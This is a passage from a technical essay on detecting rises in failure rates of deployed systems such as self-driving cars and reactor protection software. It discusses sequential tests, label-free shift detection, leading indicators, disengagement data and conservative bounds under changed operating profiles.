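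The ratio $2^n e^{-rm}$ in the cumulative-sum test also behaves like a gambler's wealth, since at the old rate its expected value is always 1. Without the floor at zero, the ratio would have at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000 at the old rate. The floor on the sum resets the ratio to 1 whenever it would fall below 1. The test therefore detects late changes quickly, but it will also eventually give a false alarm.

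### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many monitoring tools raise an alarm whenever a system's inputs change, even if the change doesn't make the system fail more often. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that ignores such harmless changes. It applies to any system whose operator learns about its errors, perhaps after a delay. In machine learning, the correct answer used to measure an error is called the label.

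The test compares two bounds. The first, $U$, is an ordinary upper confidence bound on the error rate in the original environment, which the operator computes once from a labelled sample. The second, $L_t$, is the lower end of a confidence sequence for the average error rate since deployment. The operator chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, such as five percentage points, and raises an alarm when

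$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}} .$$

If the first bound is wrong with probability at most $\delta_S$ and the second with probability at most $\delta_T$, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. Unlike the cumulative-sum test, this method allows for uncertainty about the old error rate. It requires no assumption about how the environment changes, but each error must be bounded in size and the observations must be independent. Failures on the road may not be independent, for example when one snowstorm causes several crashes in an afternoon.

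Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on two collections of deliberately damaged images. The first, MNIST-C, contains handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network on clean digits, set the tolerance at ten percentage points and fed in images in batches of 50, repeating each experiment 50 times. Clean images caused no visible deterioration. They reported results for three kinds of damage, namely motion blur, a superimposed zigzag and a shift of the digit's position. Only the shift was consistently harmful, although it would probably matter least to a human reader.

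The second collection, CIFAR-10-C, contains small colour photographs, to which they added three levels of fog. Here the system gave a set of possible answers for each photograph, and a set without the correct answer counted as an error. With a tolerance of five points, only the densest fog was consistently harmful. Fog did less damage when the system gave larger sets. The harm depends on the system and on what counts as an error, so an operator can't judge it from how different the new images look.

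An average taken since deployment responds slowly when the error rate rises. Suppose a system has made 10,000 predictions with an error rate of 10%, and the rate then jumps to 20%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average takes another 10,000 predictions to reach the limit of 15%, even without statistical uncertainty. To detect the increase sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any of these tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee: the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps, whereas the original test limits the probability of ever having one.

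Timans and colleagues avoid the average by testing whether the error rate exceeds a fixed limit at any moment. They also run a separate bet for each possible setting of a system, such as the score above which it flags an input as abnormal, so that the operator can see which settings still meet the limit. The guarantee covers each setting on its own, and it doesn't extend to an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting currently looks best. (Adaptive conformal inference, a related method covered later, uses recent errors to adjust the system's predictions instead of raising an alarm.)

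### When nobody knows which predictions were wrong

An operator usually learns of a crash but not of many smaller errors. If a car's software fails to recognise a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the error stays hidden unless someone reviews the recording. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaced the missing labels with an estimate of the error.

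One method trains a second model to predict, from the input alone, how large the first model's error will be. These predictions are often poor, so the method uses them only to separate large errors from small ones. It sets two cut-offs using labelled data from the original environment. An error counts as large if it exceeds the first cut-off, and an input is flagged if its predicted error exceeds the second. The method chooses the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below a fifth of all flags. In operation, it tracks the share of inputs that are flagged and subtracts the share of labelled inputs that were falsely flagged. The result, less a margin for sampling error, is a lower bound on the share of inputs with large errors.

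For example, suppose that the method flagged 10% of inputs in the labelled data, and that false flags made up 2% of all inputs. If it later flags 18%, at least 16% of inputs should have large errors, provided that false flags still make up no more than 2%. But if the error estimator is less accurate in the new environment and false flags have risen to 10%, only 8% of inputs are correctly flagged, the same as before, and the alarm is false.

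The main objection to the method is that the second model can fail under the same shift as the first. Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on labeled data. It held in only about half of their cases, although in the others the excess of false flags was often below one percentage point. An excess of that size matters little when the tolerance is several points, but it would be far larger than the failure rate itself when failures occur once in a million miles.

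The experiments gave mixed results. Using four tabular datasets on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, the researchers withheld some groups during training and then gradually reintroduced them. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers judged each version against the results it gave when it used the true errors, so the two versions had different lists of harmful shifts.

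In a harder test, the researchers used US census data from 2014 to train a model for each state that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then applied each model to other states and years. About 2% of the alarms were false, but the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the simpler version.

An error estimator can also miss a real increase in failures. Suppose a city resurfaces a road with a material that looks the same but is more slippery when wet. The cars skid more often, but their cameras record the same scenes as before, so the estimator predicts the same small errors. The guarantee doesn't prevent such misses because it limits only false alarms, and even a method that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

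A better estimator cannot solve this problem. As *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out, any statistic computed from the inputs alone keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do, whatever happens to the outcomes. In its tests in two domains, changes in the outcomes alone had no effect on any of the indicators. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, likewise treats accurately estimating a model's performance loss on unlabelled new data as infeasible without further assumptions.

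### Weaker assumptions and a few true labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free approach to models that keep adapting to new inputs after deployment. The method estimates likely error from the model's own uncertainty, which is one minus the probability the model assigns to its preferred answer, so it needs no second model. Each time the model changes, the method chooses a new cut-off using the original labelled data. It also relies on a weaker assumption, which allows extra false flags as long as the large errors that the method misses are at least as common. But only labels from the new environment could confirm this assumption, and a model can assign high probability to wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

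Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, removed the assumption about the estimator's quality by requiring a few true labels. Another model supplies a guessed label for every input, and people supply true labels for a small sample. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R = (\text{average error on unlabelled inputs, using guessed labels}) + (\text{average correction}),$$

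where the correction for each input in the small sample is its error according to the true label minus its error according to the guessed label. If the guesses make the system look better than it is, the correction is positive on average and cancels the bias. Bad guesses therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The method still needs the sample to be representative of current operation. If reviewers labelled only recordings with hard braking, say, the correction would be wrong for ordinary driving.

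Zhang and colleagues compared the methods with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each time step. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760. The supervised method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used only the true labels, raised one at about step 800. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm before the experiment ended. In a second task, a language model answered questions that became harder, and the error rate passed the limit at step 280. Zhang and colleagues' method raised an alarm at about step 500, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's at about step 530.

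The guessed labels thus cut the delay by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. These reductions are useful but modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The reduction also depends on how good the guesses are. On the second task, the alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest labelling model they tried and at about step 450 with the strongest.

All of these experiments concern errors common enough to count in a sample of hundreds or thousands of predictions. The methods can help an operator notice that a car's software recognises cyclists less reliably than before, but they don't show whether this leads to more injuries.

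### Leading indicators

The usual remedy for long detection delays is to monitor a leading indicator, a frequent event such as hard braking or a near miss that gives early warning about a rare one. If cars brake hard once every thousand miles, the cumulative-sum test detects a doubling of that rate after about 18,000 miles, compared with 23 million miles for a doubling of the injury rate.

The saving is real only if the indicator and the accident rate rise together. Write $s$ for the number of indicator events per mile, $\kappa$ for the probability that such an event ends in an accident, and $r_0$ for the rate of accidents that no indicator event precedes. The accident rate is then

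$$r = s\kappa + r_0 .$$

The operator observes $s$ quickly, but can infer a change in $r$ from $s$ only if $\kappa$ and $r_0$ stay about the same. A change in the environment can easily alter both. On an icy road, for example, a given hard stop is more likely to end in a collision, so $\kappa$ rises. Suppose that in summer cars brake hard once per thousand miles and one such event in 1,300 ends in an injury. The injury rate is then 77 per 100 million miles. In winter the cars drive more cautiously and brake hard 20% less often, but one event in 520 ends in an injury, so the injury rate doubles to 154 per 100 million miles even though the indicator has improved.

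A software update can have the opposite effect. If the new version brakes earlier and harder for pedestrians, $s$ rises and $\kappa$ falls, so the indicator may raise an alarm even though the car has become safer. Accidents without any warning event are another problem. A car doesn't brake for a cyclist it fails to detect, so if it gets worse at detecting cyclists, $r_0$ could rise while $s$ falls.

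Validating an indicator requires comparing it with actual accidents. Estimating $\kappa$ with a relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 accidents. At 77 injuries per 100 million miles, that means about 32 million miles in the new environment, more than the 23 million needed to detect a doubling of injuries directly. An operator can't wait for this validation in every new city, so it must rely on how stable $\kappa$ has been elsewhere. If $\kappa$ is about the same on motorways, on city streets and in rain, it is reasonable to expect a similar value in a new city. But if $\kappa$ varies fivefold among familiar conditions, an unchanged indicator in a new city is weak evidence that the accident rate is unchanged.

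It also helps to choose indicators closer to the outcome of interest, such as reported crashes when the outcome is deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death, so monitoring crashes would reduce the delay in detecting a doubling of the rate from 1.6 billion miles to about 9 million. But the number of crashes per death depends on speed, among other things, so a fleet that moved from city streets to motorways could have fewer crashes and more deaths.

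For these reasons, I think leading indicators are more useful for spotting a possible problem than for ruling one out. A sudden rise in hard braking is worth investigating even if nobody knows the value of $\kappa$, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that accidents have not become more frequent, unless there is independent evidence that $\kappa$ and $r_0$ have not changed.

### Why fewer takeovers do not prove safety

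The best-known indicator for automated vehicles is the disengagement, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system. California requires companies that test on its public roads to report disengagements every year. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) studied 51 months of reports from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. The 528 disengagements in the data became less frequent over time.

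The researchers used eight software reliability growth models. These statistical models assume that developers try to fix each fault after it causes a failure, and they extrapolate the resulting trend to predict how long the program will run before it next fails. Since the reports gave only monthly totals, the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the analysis to see whether the placement affected the results. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After correcting each one for its past errors, the researchers estimated that the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles by the end of the period.

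They considered such forecasts useful for planning further tests but rejected them as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues explained the reasons in more detail in their 2020 paper. A disengagement depends on the human driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, because they feel uneasy or the ride is uncomfortable. At other times neither the driver nor the car notices a dangerous situation, and only luck prevents harm. The mix of these cases can change as the software improves, because drivers who trust the car more may pay less attention and be slower to take over. Disengagements would then fall partly because supervision had become worse. A company that knows it will be judged on disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them without making the car safer.

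Extrapolating the trend would be unsafe even if every disengagement were a near miss. The failure rate can fall over many software updates and still rise sharply after one of them, and the forecast that matters is for the current version. If an update did raise the rate, the forecast would not change until the next failure. The same applies when the environment changes, since a trend from one city contains no information about the first week in another.

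This error would soon become apparent for disengagements. If the rate quadrupled, the median distance to the next one would fall from about 7,500 miles to under 2,000. The error could last much longer for deaths, because even at four times the human rate, the median distance to the next death is about 16 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues still regard near misses as a powerful way to find and correct faults before accidents happen, and to judge how far a system without accidents is from its safety target. They also suggest that a growth model could supply a prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference. Someone would first have to remove the unnecessary takeovers from the logs and add the dangerous situations that nobody noticed. The model's predictions at high confidence levels, such as 99%, would also need a record of being correct about that often, and researchers have rarely tested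 growth models at such levels.

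## Upper bounds for conditions that differ from those tested

Monitoring can detect a rise in the failure rate only after some of the extra failures have happened. Before the environment changes, an operator can instead set an upper bound on the failure rate that is high enough to remain true afterwards. If only the mix of conditions changes, the operator can calculate this bound from the test record and a limit on how much each condition's share may grow.

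A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, such as a dangerous rise in pressure. Each such event is called a demand, and the failure rate is the probability that the system fails on a demand. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand. The usual bound for failure-free tests applies only if each class of demand makes up the same share of demands in the tests as in operation, and the international safety standard IEC 61508 lists this among its assumptions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what bound testers can claim when the shares differ.

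### The worst case that a clean record allows

Suppose that testers run $n_i$ tests in class $i$ and $N$ tests in all, without a single failure. As before, $q_i$ is the failure rate in class $i$. Let $w_i = n_i/N$ be the class's share of the tests and $w_i'$ its share of future operation. The chance of a clean record is

$$\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i}.$$

Nobody knows the rates $q_i$, but some combinations would give the system very little chance of passing all the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo discard every combination for which this chance is below $\alpha$, say 5%, and take the highest overall rate $\sum_i w_i' q_i$ among the rest. The bound can be too low only if they have discarded the true combination, in which case the system had less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests.

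The set of remaining combinations depends only on the tests. An operator can therefore calculate bounds for many future profiles, even after the tests are over, and the 95% confidence applies to all of them together.

Since $(1-q)^n$ is never larger than $e^{-nq}$, using the exponential instead keeps a few more combinations and can only raise the bound. After taking logarithms, the condition for keeping a combination is

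$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is about 3 for 95% confidence and works like a budget. Raising $q_i$ by a small amount $x$ uses up $n_i x$ of the budget and adds $w_i' x$ to the overall rate. To find the worst case, spend the budget first on the class with the highest $w_i'/n_i$, that is, the most future use per test. If the failure rate there reaches 1, spend what is left on the class with the next highest ratio, and so on. Bishop and Povyakalo describe this as filling bins in order. Usually the budget runs out before the first bin is full, and a single class then determines the bound:

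$$q' \le \max_i\left(\frac{w_i'}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The first bin is large enough if the worst class has had at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests, or three tests for 95% confidence and five for 99%. With fewer tests, the formula still gives a valid bound, but it is higher than necessary, and for a class with no tests the bound is not useful. For vehicles, miles replace tests, and the exponential is then exact if failures occur at a constant rate per mile within each class.

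### The scale factor and the tests that remain relevant

If future operation has the same mix as the tests, $w_i'/n_i$ equals $1/N$ in every class, and the bound is the familiar $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$. Otherwise it is higher by the scale factor

$$S = \max_i \frac{w_i'}{w_i}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad q' \le S\,\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}.$$

$S$ is the largest ratio of a class's future share to its share of the tests. It can't be below 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the confidence level.

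The formula gives the same bound as $N/S$ failure-free tests with the new mix. To see why, pick from the record the largest possible collection of tests that has the new mix. The class with the highest ratio contributes all its tests, the other classes contribute only some of theirs, and the collection contains $N/S$ tests. The remaining tests are no longer relevant. Miller and colleagues had suggested discarding such tests in 1992, but Bishop and Povyakalo gave the formal justification. (Dividing by $S$ also shortens a forecast of failure-free operation.)

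The developer in the earlier example drove 275 million miles without a death, nine-tenths of them on motorways, and claimed a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the vehicle then drives half its miles in cities, $S$ is 0.5/0.1, or 5. Only 55 million of the original miles then count towards the bound, made up of the 27.5 million in cities and an equal number on motorways. The 95% bound rises to about 5.4 deaths per 100 million miles. The true rate in that example rose to 1.75, so the bound holds but is about three times the true rate.

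A second derivation of $S$ explains the difference. For any conditional rates,

$$\sum_i w_i' q_i = \sum_i \frac{w_i'}{w_i}\, w_i q_i \le S \sum_i w_i q_i .$$

So $S$ times a valid upper bound on the old overall rate is a valid upper bound on the new one, even if the record contains failures. The new rate equals $S$ times the old one only if all the failures occur in classes whose share has grown by the full factor $S$. In the example, motorways accounted for more than half of the deaths expected in testing, so the true rate rose by a factor of only 2.3.

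A small change of mix can leave some safety claims unsupported. After 5,000 failure-free tests, as at Sizewell B, the 99% bound is 0.00092, and an $S$ of 1.09 would raise it above 0.001. At 95% confidence, it would take an $S$ of 1.67 to raise the bound to 0.001.

### Extra tests of rare classes

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. In the last column, ten percentage points of demand move from class 5 to class 3.

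| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

With the original mix, the 95% bound is about 0.001. After the change, $S = 10.2/0.2 = 51$, and only about 59 of the 3,000 tests remain relevant. The simple formula then gives a bound of 0.051, while the exact calculation gives 0.040, because the exponential is a rough approximation when a class has only six tests. Both bounds are much higher than the original because about a tenth of the demands now fall in that barely tested class.

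Restoring the bound by testing more on the old mix would take 51 times as many tests. Adding tests only where they are scarce takes far fewer. With 300 extra tests in class 3, the bound after this particular change is 0.001 again. But if the ten points went to class 1 instead, it would have a share of 17.8% and only 234 tests, and the bound would be about 0.0023. (The paper's table prints 0.0022279, apparently with a digit repeated.) Adding 300 tests to every class protects against a ten-point increase in any of them.

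| Test plan | Total tests | 95% bound if any class may gain ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 3,000 | 0.040 (0.051 by the simple formula) |
| 300 extra in class 3 | 3,300 | 0.0023 |
| 300 extra in every class | 4,500 | 0.0010 |

The general rule is to add $N\Delta$ tests to each class whose share might grow by $\Delta$. Setting a minimum number of tests per class requires fewer extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of 50 very rare classes with at least five tests each, which adds no more than 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a rate of 0.001. The bound then holds only while each rare class stays below about 0.1% of demands, since five tests are about 0.1% of 4,600.

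If the testers know only that no class's share will exceed $w_{\max}$, they need

$$n_i = \frac{w_{\max}}{q_{\text{target}}}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

tests in every class. To cover every possible mix, set $w_{\max}$ to 1. A 95% bound of 0.001 then requires about 3,000 tests per class, or 15,000 for five classes and 150,000 for fifty. If no class can exceed half of all demands, half as many are enough.

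Extra tests can also reveal that the system is unsafe. The developer with 275 million mostly motorway miles would need another 110 million city miles to keep the bound of 1.09 when half the driving is in cities. At the true city rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, the vehicle has only about a 4% chance of covering that distance without a death, so the extra testing would very probably expose the problem. Such testing is easy for a reactor because demands can be simulated, but a fleet operator may have to wait for snow or send its cars somewhere snowy.

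Not every formula for a changed profile is safe. Ehrenberger had proposed the bound $\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_i w_i'^2/n_i$, which Bishop and Povyakalo showed can be too low. In their example it gives about 0.006, compared with the exact bound of 0.040. (They print 0.00207, which is roughly the sum without the logarithm.)

All these bounds assume that only the mix of conditions changes. If the failure rate within each condition may also rise, by at most a factor $c$, the bound becomes $cS$ times the original. For example, if $S$ is 5 and the failure rate within every condition could double, the bound rises tenfold. The test record contains no information about $c$, so the assessor needs other grounds for choosing its value.

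### Rescaling by how often the code runs

Someone who divides operation into classes has to judge which differences matter to the system. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, had instead tried measuring how often each segment of a program runs.

The starting point is a bound on failures caused by faults that remain after testing. Suppose a fault causes a failure with probability $\lambda$ on each test, and programmers remove it after its first failure. The chance that it survives $T$ tests and causes a failure on the next is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$. This is small for a large $\lambda$, because testers have probably found the fault, and small for a tiny $\lambda$, because the fault rarely causes a failure. The maximum, at $\lambda = 1/(T+1)$, is below $1/(eT)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. A program that started with $F$ faults therefore has a failure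 probability below $F/(eT)$. Unlike the bounds above, this is a limit on an average, with no confidence level, and it requires an estimate of $F$.

Suppose next that segment $j$, with $L_j$ of the program's $L$ lines, runs $u_j$ times per test and $u_j'$ times per use in operation. Bishop assumes that each fault lies in one segment, that any line is equally likely to contain it, and that it causes failures in proportion to how often the segment runs. The bound then changes by the factor

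$$R = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\cdot\frac{u_j'}{u_j},$$

which is a weighted average of the ratios, whereas $S$ is the largest ratio. Take a program with one segment that always runs and two branches of the same length. If 99% of the tests go down one branch and operation is evenly split, $R$ is about 17. If the tests are evenly split, $R$ is 1 whatever happens in operation. Bishop calls such a test profile "fair", though he doubts that testers can achieve a perfectly fair one for a realistic program.

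If the analyst can put an upper limit on how often each segment runs in a single use, substituting these limits for $u_j'$ gives the largest possible $R$ for any future profile. This requires fixed limits on loops and subroutine calls. Each segment that can run should also have run in testing, although Bishop has a way of assigning a small equivalent rate to segments that haven't.

He tried this on a program that decides when to shut down a reactor, using 10,000 tests with each of three distributions of input values.

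| Test inputs | Largest $R$ with the other two distributions | Maximum $R$ for any profile |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 1.21 | 6.6 |
| Mostly extreme values | 6.17 | 10.0 |
| Mostly central values | 346 | 1,059 |

Tests with central values seldom ran the code that checks for readings outside the normal range, so the result was very sensitive to a change of profile. Bishop also measured how often each of 12 known faults caused failures under each distribution, then calculated the failure probabilities if the distribution changed after testing. These stayed below the rescaled bounds. A second program, from the European Space Agency, gave consistent results with 28 known faults, but it could call itself without limit, so it had no maximum.

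Two programs are little evidence, and Bishop acknowledged that his assumption about proportional failures is open to challenge. A segment may run as often as before and still fail more because the values it receives have changed. This is a serious problem for automated vehicles, because a typical neural network runs the same code on every camera image, in sunshine or in snow. $R$ would therefore stay close to 1 however much harder the images became. The method suits conventional software with many branches. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) later gave a bound based on failure-free tests of a program's components.

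### Uncertainty sets without classes

Rain, traffic and visibility vary continuously, so any division into classes puts some different conditions together. Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation study decisions that must remain good under a range of probability distributions. They usually limit how far the future distribution may be from the observed one. All the distributions within that limit form the uncertainty set, and the robust bound is the highest failure rate under any of them.

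**A cap on the density ratio** is most closely related to $S$. If no situation becomes more than $B$ times as frequent as in the tests, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of $B$, by the same argument as before. The cap assumes that situations that never occur in the test environment never occur in operation either, since $B$ times zero is zero. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) applies such a cap to systems that may decline to answer some inputs but must answer a minimum share of them. It constructs two environments that are hard to tell apart from a limited sample, although in one of them no setting of the system meets the error limit. A method that rarely certifies an unsafe system must therefore usually refuse to certify in both, even if nothing has shifted since testing.

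**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most $\tau$ between the tested and operating conditions, a failure rate of $q$ in testing can rise to at most $q+\tau$ in operation. This bound holds even if the system fails in every entirely new situation, as long as such situations make up no more than a fraction $\tau$ of operation. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) subtracts a similar allowance from the tolerated probability of a bad outcome, to account for possible errors in a robot's estimates of its surroundings.

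**Kullback–Leibler divergence** measures how much a new distribution $P'$ differs from an old one $P$ by the average logarithm of their ratio,

$$D(P'\,\|\,P) = \sum_x P'(x)\ln\frac{P'(x)}{P(x)} .$$

A Kullback–Leibler ball contains every $P'$ for which this is at most a chosen radius $\eta$. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) gives a general formula for the highest expected loss over such a ball,

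$$\min_{\lambda>0}\;\Bigl\{\lambda\ln E\bigl[e^{\text{loss}/\lambda}\bigr] + \lambda\eta\Bigr\},$$

where the average $E$ is over the old distribution. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the worst-case rate is the value $q'$ above $q$ that satisfies

$$q'\ln\frac{q'}{q} + (1-q')\ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q} = \eta .$$

For a starting failure rate of 0.001, a radius of 0.01 allows a rate of up to about 0.008, and a radius of 0.1 allows up to about 0.037. The table compares these bounds with those for the other sets and for a much lower starting rate.

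| Uncertainty set | Worst case from 0.001 | Worst case from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio up to 10 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| Total variation up to 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence up to 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence up to 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.012 |

Only the density-ratio set limits the new failure rate to a fixed multiple of the original. The other sets allow a small fraction of operation to change completely, and when failures are very rare, that fraction accounts for most of the bound. For example, at the human-driving death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01 allows almost one death per thousand miles, which is too high to be a useful bound.

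A smaller radius would help, but it is hard to justify. Limiting a rare failure to $\rho$ times its old rate $q$ requires a radius of at most about $q(\rho\ln\rho-\rho+1)$, which is about 0.0000004 for a doubling of a rate of one in a million. The same expression determines the delay of the cumulative-sum test, which would need about 18 million miles to detect that doubling with the threshold used earlier. Data alone could therefore justify a radius this small only after roughly as many miles in the new environment as it takes to detect the doubling directly.

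**Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. It takes account of how similar situations are, so a change from light rain to slightly heavier rain counts as a small shift. If the probability of failure changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between situations, a shift of Wasserstein distance $d$ raises the failure rate by at most $Kd$. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a computable upper limit on $K$ for a neural network.

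When the outcome is simply failure or success, no such $K$ exists at the boundary between the two. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) shows, for yes-or-no decisions, that the worst case then depends on how much probability lies close to the boundary. Suppose that a car fails to stop in time in 0.1% of emergency stops, and that in another 1% it stops with less than a metre to spare, evenly spread over that metre. If each of those near misses lengthens by the distance it had to spare, which is half a metre on average, they all become failures. The average stopping distance over all emergency stops grows by only half a centimetre, but the failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.011. To calculate this kind of bound, a developer needs to know how often its cars only just avoid failure, so a log of failures alone isn't enough.

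Severity can also change greatly between two distributions that are a small distance apart. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves this by adding a rare group of much worse events, with weight $2/N$, to a distribution. When $N$ is a million, the severity that one event in a million exceeds can rise from 14 to at least 24, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance both stay below 0.00005.

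The user of any of these sets must also choose which distribution it limits. If the set limits only the distribution of operating conditions, as in the Wasserstein example of rain, the bound still requires the failure rate within each condition to stay constant. A set that limits the joint distribution of conditions and outcomes also allows those rates to change, but its radius has to be large enough to cover both kinds of change. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) keeps the two kinds of change separate in its bound on how much the reliability of a prediction can fall.

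### How researchers choose the size of the set

Many published rules for choosing a radius account for sampling error, not for a change in the environment. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) lists the standard rules for Kullback–Leibler balls. One uses the fact that, with $K$ classes and $n$ observations, $2n$ times the divergence between the observed and true distributions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. For five classes and 3,000 observations, the 95% radius is about 0.0016. With three million observations, it is a thousand times smaller, regardless of how much the operating environment is about to change.

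The corresponding rule for Wasserstein distance has a different weakness, which is that the radius shrinks slowly when each observation consists of many measurements. In the version that *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* reproduces, the radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/K}$ for $K$ measurements per observation. With 25 measurements, halving the radius takes more than 30 million times as much data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that a smaller radius may work, because a bound can be high enough even if the set doesn't contain the true distribution.

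A radius set by resampling existing data still reflects only the variation within one environment. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) sets its radius this way, by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and measuring their distance from it. The paper mainly addresses the excessive caution of Wasserstein sets when extreme events are rare, and it proposes a mixture of Wasserstein distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence.

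A Kullback–Leibler ball around the observed data only changes the weights of events that have already occurred. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that with 50 scenarios the bound stops rising once the radius reaches $\ln 50$, about 3.9, because all the weight is then on the worst scenario. If none of the observed events is a failure, the worst-case failure rate is zero at every radius. An assessor whose record has no failures must therefore first calculate an ordinary upper confidence bound, such as 0.001 after 3,000 tests, and apply the uncertainty set to that.

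A more relevant approach is to check how large the radius would have had to be for the bound to hold on past data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses a radius for which the bound held in at least 90% of validation batches. This method uses evidence about actual errors, but it protects against a new environment only if the validation batches contain changes of similar size.

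### How the bounds have performed

Researchers have seldom tested such bounds on real changes of environment, and the most informative test used psychology experiments rather than failure data. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, taken from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same experiments. They used the result at one site to predict the result at another, then checked how often their 95% intervals contained the actual result.

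Intervals that ignored differences between sites too rarely contained the results they were meant to predict. Adjusting for the participants' age, gender and other recorded characteristics didn't solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse. Worst-case intervals from a Kullback–Leibler ball reached 95% coverage, but they were much wider than necessary. Jin and colleagues set the ball's radius at the 99th percentile of the divergences between sites. In one version, they estimated these divergences from the results they were trying to predict, which is impossible in practice. With radii taken from other sites, the intervals had higher coverage than necessary and were still very wide.

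Jin and colleagues assumed that the unexplained difference between two sites, suitably standardised, was no larger than the difference in their recorded characteristics. This gave shorter intervals that usually kept their 95% coverage. The assumption has some support when laboratories try to copy one another and differ by accident, but Jin and colleagues warn against extending it to deliberate changes, such as recruiting a different age group. An operator makes such a change when it chooses a new city because it is larger or wetter.

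More recent tests also suggest that a bound holds while conditions stay within the range it was designed for. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrated a 5% limit on violations by a robot's control system. In four comparisons, including three with altered test conditions, the median violation rate was between 2.7% and 4.4%. When the researchers raised one test parameter further and further beyond the calibrated range, the median rose to 5.4%, then 8.7%, then 11.2%. They recommend calibrating on a slightly wider range than one expects to meet. However, these were standard test suites, and the researchers chose the changes.

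A bound that does not account for shift sometimes still holds after the environment changes. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), prediction sets with no allowance for shift stayed reliable on four datasets with documented changes, such as new users of a shopping site, but failed badly on another. A robust bound would have been needlessly loose on the first four. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) measured one effect of such looseness on four datasets without a real shift, where adding a Wasserstein allowance always reduced the share of queries that a system could answer within its error limit.

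By contrast, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that estimates of performance in a new setting were too optimistic when they ignored unrecorded variables. None of this evidence concerns failures as rare as serious crashes, for which the choice of set matters most.

### Is the size of the set only a guess?

A fair objection to robust bounds is that they replace an unknown failure rate with an unknown radius. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) raises a related objection, that worst-case bounds based on distances between distributions are intractable without strong assumptions about what one can observe.

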